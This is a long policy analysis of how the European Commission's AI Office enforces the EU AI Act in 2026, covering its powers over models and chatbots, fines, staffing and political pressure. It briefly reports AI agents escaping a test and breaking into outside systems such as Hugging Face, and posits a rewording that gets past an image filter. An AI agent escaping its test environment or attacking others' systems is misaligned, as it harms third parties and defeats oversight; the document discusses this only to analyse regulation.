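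The spokesperson's statement, as reported, does not go as far as the headline, which presents this as a failure to follow the EU's rules. Euractiv itself notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI could also argue that the agents ran on a model the Act does not cover, or that it did not know about the attack until the researchers found it.

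If none of these defences holds, the date of the attack will probably not protect OpenAI, because the report was still missing after 2 August.

#### The next incident

Herbosch and Bastians warned that companies may not have to report similar incidents in future. If an agent escapes from a test and runs only on an unreleased model, its developer can argue that Article 55 does not apply and that it need not report the incident. The AI Office would then learn of the incident only if the developer volunteered the information, or if the victim or outside researchers discovered it, as happened with RubyGems.

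## Separate powers over the model provider's own products

Many companies that provide general-purpose AI models also sell chatbots and agents built on them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has supervised most of these products alone, under rules that the AI Omnibus added to the Act. It can inspect a company's premises and impose daily penalties for non-compliance, powers it lacks when the problem is the model itself.

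### Which products the Commission supervises

The 2024 Act already let the AI Office supervise a system whose provider had also developed the underlying model. The AI Omnibus made this competence exclusive and extended it. Under the new Article 75(1), as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, the AI Office alone supervises:

- AI systems built on a general-purpose AI model, if the same provider or companies in the same corporate group developed both;
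- AI systems that are, or sit inside, a very large online platform or search engine that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act.

Google's Gemini app falls under the AI Office because Google develops both the app and the model. An AI feature inside Instagram also falls under the AI Office, regardless of who made the model, because Instagram is a designated platform.

National authorities usually supervise a product built on another group's model. Microsoft holds only a minority stake in OpenAI, so the two are probably not one group, and national authorities would supervise a Microsoft assistant built on an OpenAI model. If Microsoft put the same assistant inside Bing, a designated search engine, the Commission would supervise it. Article 75(1) does not settle who supervises a product that switches between its maker's model and another company's.

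The Commission's exclusive competence covers the providers of these systems. It covers deployers, the companies and bodies that use a system in their work, only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group. So if a small company supplies an AI feature under its own name to a very large platform, the Commission supervises the small company and a national authority supervises the platform's use of the feature.

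#### The exceptions

Four kinds of system stay with national authorities even if the provider built them on its own model:

- systems related to products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and cars;
- high-risk systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply and road traffic;
- systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)";
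- high-risk systems for the administration of justice.

The third exception has a drafting problem. Article 74(6) concerns only financial institutions, so read literally, the exception for police and border authorities covers nothing. The legislators are very unlikely to have intended that, and a court would probably apply the Article 74(6) limit only to financial institutions.

None of the exceptions applies to systems on very large platforms. The Commission also supervises high-risk systems meant to influence elections. These are in the same point of Annex III as the administration of justice, but the exception does not cover them. The European Data Protection Supervisor, not the AI Office, supervises the systems that EU institutions use.

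A national authority that suspects an infringement by a provider under the AI Office's supervision can send the office a reasoned request to act. The AI Office must reply within four months, either announcing that it will use its powers or explaining why it won't.

### When the rules apply

The AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 but set no separate starting date for Articles 75 to 75d, so they began to apply on the Act's general date of 2 August, as Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* confirms. The Commission has had all these powers since that day, but many of the rules it will use them to enforce start to apply later.

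| Rule for AI systems | Enforceable from |
|---|---|
| Original prohibited practices, such as harmful manipulation | 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency, such as telling users that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
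| Rules for high-risk systems in sensitive fields | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission considers the bans on manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities particularly relevant to AI agents, and says compliance may require safeguards in an agent's design.

Some high-risk systems will also need an outside assessment before release. When the AI Office supervises the system, the Commission will be responsible for the assessment and will have approved testing bodies carry it out at the provider's expense. The Commission has no comparable check on models before release.

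### Questions, inspections and evidence

A Council of the EU document on the original proposal shows that the details of these powers were to come in an implementing act. The legislators instead wrote the details into the Act itself, so these powers have a firmer legal basis than the interim measures in the Procedural Regulation.

Article 75a gives the AI Office the powers of a national market surveillance authority, along with some additional ones. The Office can use many of these powers before it opens a formal investigation, which requires reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement. If it finds an infringement, it can recover the full cost of its work from the company, including staff time.

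Under Article 75a, the AI Office can ask for information by simple request or by decision. A company may ignore a simple request, and the AI Office must tell the company that it may. Article 91, which covers models, doesn't distinguish between the two, and legislators left it unchanged when they wrote the distinction into Article 75a in July 2026. This weakens the argument that a model provider may safely ignore the AI Office's first request for information.

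The fines for failing to answer or answering falsely are also different. A company that disobeys a decision requesting information about its chatbot risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover, while one that answers with false information risks up to 1%. On paper, the maximum fine is therefore lower for lying than for not answering. The legislators probably did not intend this, and the Commission could try to apply the higher limit to a company that lied, because the company would still have failed to provide the correct information.

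The AI Office may order a company to explain its AI system, give access to it, and keep any data and documents the office needs. A duty to keep documents is useful against a company that routinely deletes its logs, but the Commission has no express power to impose one on a model provider.

#### Inspections

During an inspection, officials may enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff and record their answers, and seal rooms or files. They must tell the company the subject and purpose of the inspection. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. Some national laws require a judge's permission first. The judge may check whether the inspection is arbitrary or excessive, but not whether it is necessary.

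The officials can enter only premises in the EU. Most leading developers do their research elsewhere, so inspectors at a Dublin office might find sales and compliance records but little about how the company built its chatbot. Article 75a also allows remote inspections but does not specify how they would work.

The inspection power applies to AI systems, but evidence found in an inspection could also help in a case about a model. Suppose inspectors looking into a chatbot find an email showing that the company never assessed the model's systemic risks. Article 75a(8) allows the AI Office to use the information only for the purpose of the AI Act, but that could include a case about the model because the Act contains the rules on models.

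The company would object that the Commission was using an inspection power it doesn't have over models. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not use documents from an inspection for purposes outside its stated subject, but may start a new inquiry to check information it found there. By that standard, the Commission could not rely on the email directly, but it could send an Article 91 request for the missing risk assessment.

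#### AI inside very large platforms

Under recital 32, AI on very large platforms is assessed first through the risk assessments and audits required by the Digital Services Act. The AI Office can still investigate infringements of the AI Act afterwards. However, the Commission may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

This could matter for Grok, the chatbot built into the platform X. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform. If Grok produced such images today, the AI Office could also act under the ban that began on 2 December. Without X's consent, it would have to collect its own evidence.

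### Commitments, orders and fines

Under Article 75b, a company under investigation can offer commitments to comply with any relevant rule, and the AI Office can make them binding. The equivalent procedure for models covers only systemic risk. Article 75c, unlike Article 101, expressly allows a fine for breaking a binding commitment.

If the company offers nothing acceptable, the AI Office sends it preliminary findings and explains which measures it is considering. It can then adopt a decision that establishes the infringement and orders the company to comply within a reasonable period. If the company fails to act, the 2019 Market Surveillance Regulation allows the AI Office to ban the product or order it withdrawn or recalled. As a last resort against a serious risk, the AI Office can also require that access to a website be restricted. Before it bans or withdraws a product, it must notify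 the authority responsible for the national market concerned.

The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines*. For most other infringements, it is €15 million or 3%. The maximum fine for a chatbot can therefore be more than twice the maximum for the model underneath it.

The AI Omnibus extended the lower limits for small and medium-sized companies to slightly larger ones, called small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices.

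Article 101 requires intent or negligence for a fine, while Article 75c doesn't mention fault. A court might still require fault, as the Court of Justice did for data protection fines in *Deutsche Wohnen*.

#### Five per cent of what?

The AI Office can impose periodic penalty payments to make a company submit to an investigation or inspection, answer a binding information request, keep its commitments or obey a decision. Rijo calls this a "5% daily penalty power", which leaves out what the 5% is a percentage of.

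Under Article 75c, the daily payment may not exceed 5% of the company's "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" from the previous year. The wording is ambiguous. If "average daily" applies to both income and turnover, the limit for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion is about €2.7 million a day. If it applies only to income, the limit is €1 billion a day, at which the company would owe its entire annual turnover after 20 days.

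The lower figure is almost certainly right. The legislators took the phrase from the Digital Services Act, where it is usually read as average daily turnover, and Article 75c requires the payments to be proportionate. Even so, €2.7 million a day adds up to €1 billion over a year.

These provisions also make it harder to argue that the Commission can impose daily penalties on model providers. In July 2026 the legislators set a rate for daily penalties involving AI systems and listed when they can be used, but added neither the rate nor the list to Article 101.

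### Rights of defence and the October draft

Article 75d gives companies the right to be heard and access to the AI Office's file, on terms the two sides negotiate. If they can't agree, the AI Office decides the terms. Companies can't see internal documents or correspondence with national authorities. The AI Office must publish its decisions on commitments, infringements and penalties, including the companies' names, whereas Article 101 doesn't require this for fines on model providers.

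On 12 October 2026 the Commission published a draft implementing regulation with the details. According to Rijo, the draft has nine articles on access to the file, business secrets and limitation periods. As with models, only outside advisers would get access to the file. The consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the text before the end of the year.

The draft does not appear to have become law by early December. The Future of Life Institute still called it a draft in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), dated 19 November. The institute broadly supports the draft but wants better protection for third parties that give the Commission information, and equal treatment of the parties on time limits.

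The Commission can investigate without the regulation, because the Act sets out its powers and the basic rights of defence. The main thing missing is a list of the steps that restart the five-year limitation period, and no infringement since August 2026 is close to that limit.

### The two sets of powers compared

| | General-purpose AI models | The provider's own AI systems, and AI on very large platforms |
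|---|---|---|
| Main articles | 91 to 93 and 101 | 75 to 75d |
| Rules enforced | Chapter V | The rest of the Act's rules for AI systems, as they become applicable |
| Inspection of premises | No | Yes, in the EU |
| Access to the model | Yes, including weights and source code, on the grounds in Article 92 | Access to the system; source code only for high-risk systems and under strict conditions |
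| Removal from the market | The Commission requests it and can fine a refusal | The AI Office can order it |
| Binding commitments | Only on systemic risk | On any relevant rule |
| Periodic penalties | Almost certainly not | Up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day |
| Maximum fine | 3% or €15 million | 7% or €35 million for prohibited practices, 3% or €15 million for most other infringements |

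Access to a system may in practice include some access to the model inside it. But if the AI Office used Article 75a to demand a model's weights, the provider would object that the Office was avoiding the conditions of Article 92, such as consulting the AI Board. The Commission would be safer using Article 75a for access to systems and Article 92 for access to models.

### One company with two faults

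Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of €10 billion provides a model with systemic risk and a chatbot built on it. In January 2027 a woman complains to the AI Office that users are making nude images of her with the chatbot. The AI Office also learns that the company never assessed whether the model could help with cyberattacks.

For the chatbot, the AI Office opens an investigation under Article 75a. It orders the company to keep its records of user prompts and give officials access to the chatbot, and inspects its Dublin office. The officials find that a well-known rewording gets past the image filter and that the company had ignored earlier complaints. The AI Office sends preliminary findings, then orders the company to install adequate safeguards. The maximum fine is €700 million, and if the company misses the deadline, the AI Office can add penalties of up to about €1.4 million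 a day.

The missing risk assessment concerns the model, so the Commission starts with a request under Article 91. If the answer is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It could also skip the request, because the model carries systemic risk. If the evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can request safeguards under Article 93. It can also fine the company up to €300 million for breaching Article 55, but it cannot charge a daily penalty or inspect the Dublin office for evidence about the model.

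The Commission could impose both fines because the company did two different things wrong. Its case for imposing both would be weaker if one failure in training the model had caused both infringements. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights restricts punishing a company twice for the same facts, so the company would at least have a good argument for a lower total fine.

Fixing the chatbot would not protect people from other products built on the same model. If a Danish company sold an image tool that used the model through an API, the Danish authorities would supervise that tool. The Commission would have to use Article 93 to change the model for everyone.

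## Staff, priorities and political pressure

The AI Office has to supervise both models and chatbots with a small staff. Just before enforcement began, a Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 people in six teams. Two of those teams, regulation and compliance (34 people) and AI safety (38 people), handle most of the enforcement work.

Other counts are close to these. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the two units together, and The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* counts 36 in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen, replying to a member of the European Parliament, said the safety unit had over 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds.

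The safety unit covers four main kinds of risk at all the leading developers, which leaves nine or ten people for each kind of risk. Contractors and the scientific panel can do some of the testing, but Commission staff still have to write the requests, judge the evidence and defend the result against a provider's specialists.

### The 38 extra posts

The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Soares reported on 30 July that the posts depended on the EU's 2027 budget. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, was therefore premature in reporting the next day that the office was "now expanding" by that number and that the new staff would begin monitoring companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. According to Politis, the Commission was advertising contract jobs in the two units and expected about 40 positions to become available during 2027.

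The Commission also requested the 38 posts for a different job, its new work on AI systems (model providers' own products and AI on very large platforms). The request is in the financial statement attached to its original AI Omnibus proposal, which the Council of the EU has published. The Commission planned to move another 15 people to this work from elsewhere in the office. It said it could not spare more because its staff were already fully occupied with implementing the Act.

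The new posts may therefore add little to the supervision of models, and the transfers could even reduce it. The Commission did expect some overlap, since people who examine a company's chatbot learn things that help them evaluate the model inside it. That seems realistic, but it is a side benefit, whereas some press coverage implied that there would be 38 extra model supervisors.

It is not clear whether the posts survived the budget negotiations, and nobody seems to have announced what happened to the AI Office's request. In its *Draft general budget of the European Union for the financial year 2027* (2026), the Council of the EU accepted the staffing tables the Commission had proposed, but sought a cut of €55 million to Digital Europe, the EU's digital technology funding programme. Those tables list officials and temporary staff but not contract staff, so the Council's acceptance doesn't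 settle the matter. Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 11 November, according to the European Parliament's *Budgetary procedure 2027* (2026). Parliament then adopted the budget by 406 votes to 184, The Brussels Times reported on 25 November in *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026).

Even if the office gets all 38 posts, few of the new staff will have started by the time the Commission decides whether to open its first proceedings.

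### How many people would be enough?

In May, five MEPs from several political groups wrote to the Commission that the office's resources did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity" of its tasks, The Next Web reports. One was Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, whose party is not among those that usually want stricter rules.

The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph, who does not explain how the think tank reached this figure. Without the assumptions behind it, such as how many models the office would evaluate each year, the figure is best read as a rough estimate from an organisation that also campaigns for stronger enforcement. It is not directly comparable with the office's present total of 145 staff, which includes teams that promote AI and have little to do with enforcement.

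| | People |
|---|---|
| The two main enforcement units, July 2026 | 72 |
| The same units with all 38 requested posts | 110 |
| Pour Demain's minimum for model supervision alone, by 2030 | 160 |

Christoph says that the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act had a larger staff than its team for AI models, and direct experience from years of competition cases. In early 2025 the Commission aimed to have about 200 people working on that law by the end of the year. The Digital Services Act also lets the Commission fund this work by charging the largest platforms an annual fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Chapter V of the AI Act contains no such fee, so anyone who wants more model supervisors has to secure money from the general budget.

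The closest comparison for testing is the British government's AI Security Institute. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* cites figures from the Centre for Future Generations showing that the institute began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. These figures date from 2025 and cover starting funds, not current budgets. The gap in testing capacity was probably wider than the gap in funding, since the institute has no rules to enforce and can spend nearly everything on research and testing. Ian Hogarth, its chair, credited its freedom from much of the civil service's bureaucracy. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

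I think 72 people are enough for the kind of enforcement the Commission has done so far. They can write to 30 companies, read the answers, and probably run one or two fining cases. Even with the contractors' help, they could not evaluate every leading model in depth each time its developer changed it. The office therefore has to set priorities, and people disagree about what those should be.

### Early action or dialogue first

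In July 2026, think tanks, MEPs and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and to Virkkunen. According to Soares, they asked the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve" and argued that the rules' credibility depended on imposing penalties where appropriate.

Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". She wanted the message on record before the first decisions so that it would not look like criticism after the fact. By her count, only about 35 people work on enforcement, so she argued that they should focus on the few developers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. SaferAI has some interest in the outcome because it belongs to the group that won the AI Office's CBRN contract.

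The case for acting early rests partly on experience with the Digital Services Act. Christoph argues that platforms that might have treated that law as a formality took it seriously once they saw the Commission request information and publish preliminary findings. Companies decide how much to spend on compliance by looking at what happens to their competitors. Informal dialogue can't influence those decisions in the same way, because other companies never see it.

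The European Commission prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues. These suit a small office because an engineer can clear up a misunderstanding about a test in one call, while a formal request needs lawyers, a deadline and a file that may end up in court. But a provider can draw out a dialogue for months. Two other EU bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, have called for strong and effective enforcement of AI rules, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

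The Commission sent its first formal requests three weeks after it gained the power to do so, which is not slow, but it did not name the recipients at the time and has announced no decision since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by early October the Commission faced criticism within the EU over both the pace of enforcement and the resources devoted to it.

In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain made the argument in an open letter to the heads of government in the European Council. Two MEPs, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also signed it. According to Uuk, the signatories described a "seismic shift" in systemic risk during 2026, saying that new models had acquired dangerous hacking abilities and some had attacked European IT systems. Besides full enforcement, they asked the EU to support an international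 Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada had proposed. They also argued that these measures would benefit European companies.

Bloomberg's sources expect the Commission to open proceedings in December or January. That would be within Touzet's six months and would match the pace of the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened its first case about four months after the largest platforms' duties began.

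#### "A corporate blog"

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog," according to The Next Web. He reportedly cited the incident in calling on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

According to officials, OpenAI told the Commission before it told the public, so Benifei's "we" applies to Parliament and the public but not to the AI Office. His complaint is still partly justified, because providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, not to Parliament, and the Act does not require the office to publish the reports. MEPs therefore have to rely on what companies and the Commission choose to tell them when judging whether the office is responding properly.

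### Which risks should come first?

Even people who want firm enforcement disagree about what it should target. Touzet suggested starting with cyber risks but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because there had been no visible "warning shot". Her remarks were published before OpenAI's break-in had been fully explained.

Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, by contrast told Bertuzzi that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and that the Commission must not spend its resources solely on cyberattacks and loss of control. She wanted it to ask whether developers had also considered fundamental rights and risks to society. In November the members of the Act's advisory forum elected her as one of their two co-chairs, which gives her a regular channel to the Commission, though the forum can only advise.

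Because the AI Office has so little capacity, Voss hoped it would not waste effort on "niche concerns" and would align its priorities with those of the officials who regulate online platforms.

The August requests put safety questions to the most advanced developers and copyright questions to a larger group, so each camp got some of what it wanted. This was possible because the two kinds of work take very different amounts of staff time. One official can check in a morning whether 30 companies have published a training summary, while a team of specialists may need weeks to find out whether one model can help someone attack a power grid.

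Touzet's priorities seem right to me for those specialists. Data protection and equality authorities can already act on many privacy violations and cases of discrimination, and the platform team can act on much of what worries Voss. No other EU regulator can demand access to a model and test whether it helps with cyberattacks. But Lazaro Cabrera's point still applies to the paperwork, because a provider's risk assessment must also cover fundamental rights, and staff can read it without a laboratory.

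### The case for caution

Industry groups have mostly argued for delaying or simplifying the rules, and have said less about how the Commission should enforce them. In a 2025 open letter, a group of large European companies asked for a two-year pause. According to Veth, they called the regulatory landscape "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" and wanted the pause to include the duties for general-purpose models. They did not get a pause for those duties. Bertuzzi summarises the industry's wider objection as the expense of complying, because companies would have to spend money on lawyers that they could use to hire engineers. As a result, Europeans might get some of the most advanced models a few weeks later than people elsewhere.

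In the Digital SME Alliance's *Joint Letter*, smaller companies complained that only 15 of the 45 technical standards the Act calls for had been published. They argued that large technology companies could handle the uncertainty with their compliance teams, but small ones could not. This was a good reason to postpone the high-risk rules, which the legislators did. It is a much weaker reason to postpone the rules for general-purpose models, because the Code of Practice has filled most of the gap there since July 2025.

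The same alliance did not want the Commission to be lenient with the largest developers. After the Hugging Face incident it complained, in a statement that Soares quotes, that "Europe's response to it has been silence". A small software company can consistently want both more time for its own paperwork and more control over the model it depends on.

The developers have said little in public against enforcement. Tom Duff Gordon, who heads OpenAI's policy work in the region, told Bertuzzi that the company had collaborated closely with the Commission and would continue to. The state of the science is a better argument for caution than any of these. Bertuzzi notes that officials have little prior experience and that experts do not agree on how to prevent harm at scale. A provider accused of inadequate testing will ask what adequate testing would have been. If the Commission can't answer that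 in its first case, it may lose in court and leave every other provider better off.

That is a reason to choose the first case carefully, but it doesn't justify waiting when a breach is clear, such as a missing training summary or a false answer to a formal request.

### Pressure from Washington

The US government has repeatedly attacked the EU's digital rules when they affect American companies. In July 2026, after the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. That law regulates competition on large platforms, not AI models. But Google is also one of the main model providers, and the fine came shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act began.

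Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, warned Bertuzzi that Washington could treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on US commercial interests. He pointed to its reaction to the Google fine and to an earlier Commission action in December 2025. That month, the US trade representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies, including Mistral. Mistral is Europe's leading model developer, so American retaliation over the AI Act could hit a company that the Act also regulates.

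Some evidence suggests that such pressure has influenced the Act. Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement of application* named the United States as one source of the pressure behind the November 2025 proposal to delay parts of it. The Commission insisted that the changes were minor, and the late standards were also a reason for delay. But the start date did not change for the powers over general-purpose models, which affect the leading American developers most directly.

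No published evidence shows that the US government asked the Commission to spare a particular developer, or that the Commission softened or postponed a step under Chapter V for fear of retaliation. The Commission's preference for dialogue and its silence about recipients are consistent with such a fear, but equally consistent with ordinary regulatory habit. The Google fine also suggests that the Commission is still willing to act against American companies. Political considerations could still affect the timing of a decision, because the AI Office answers to the Commission's leadership, but outsiders would find such influence very hard to prove.

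Some American politicians support controls on AI. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off any model that costs $100 million or more to train.

#### After the November elections

In early October, Virkkunen acknowledged that the US government opposed international AI rules because it thought they would hold back innovation, but she said regulation could build the trust that innovation depends on. According to Uuk, Trump had dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax". The EU backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Virkkunen said the EU would keep enforcing its own rules.

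A month later the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. According to Uuk's summary, the Financial Times reported that the EU was renewing its push for a global agreement, hoping that a weakened Trump would make one more likely. Von der Leyen saw cooperation with Congress as an opening for talks on worldwide AI rules, but did not expect quick results. Virkkunen said that the EU was pursuing such rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, because incidents like the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders and would probably recur.

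Both officials were talking about diplomacy, and neither said that the elections had changed how the Commission would enforce the AI Act. The immediate threat to Brussels has not changed much, because the president still largely controls trade measures, visas and export controls. The new Congress does not sit until January 2027, so the old one will still be in office if the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in December.
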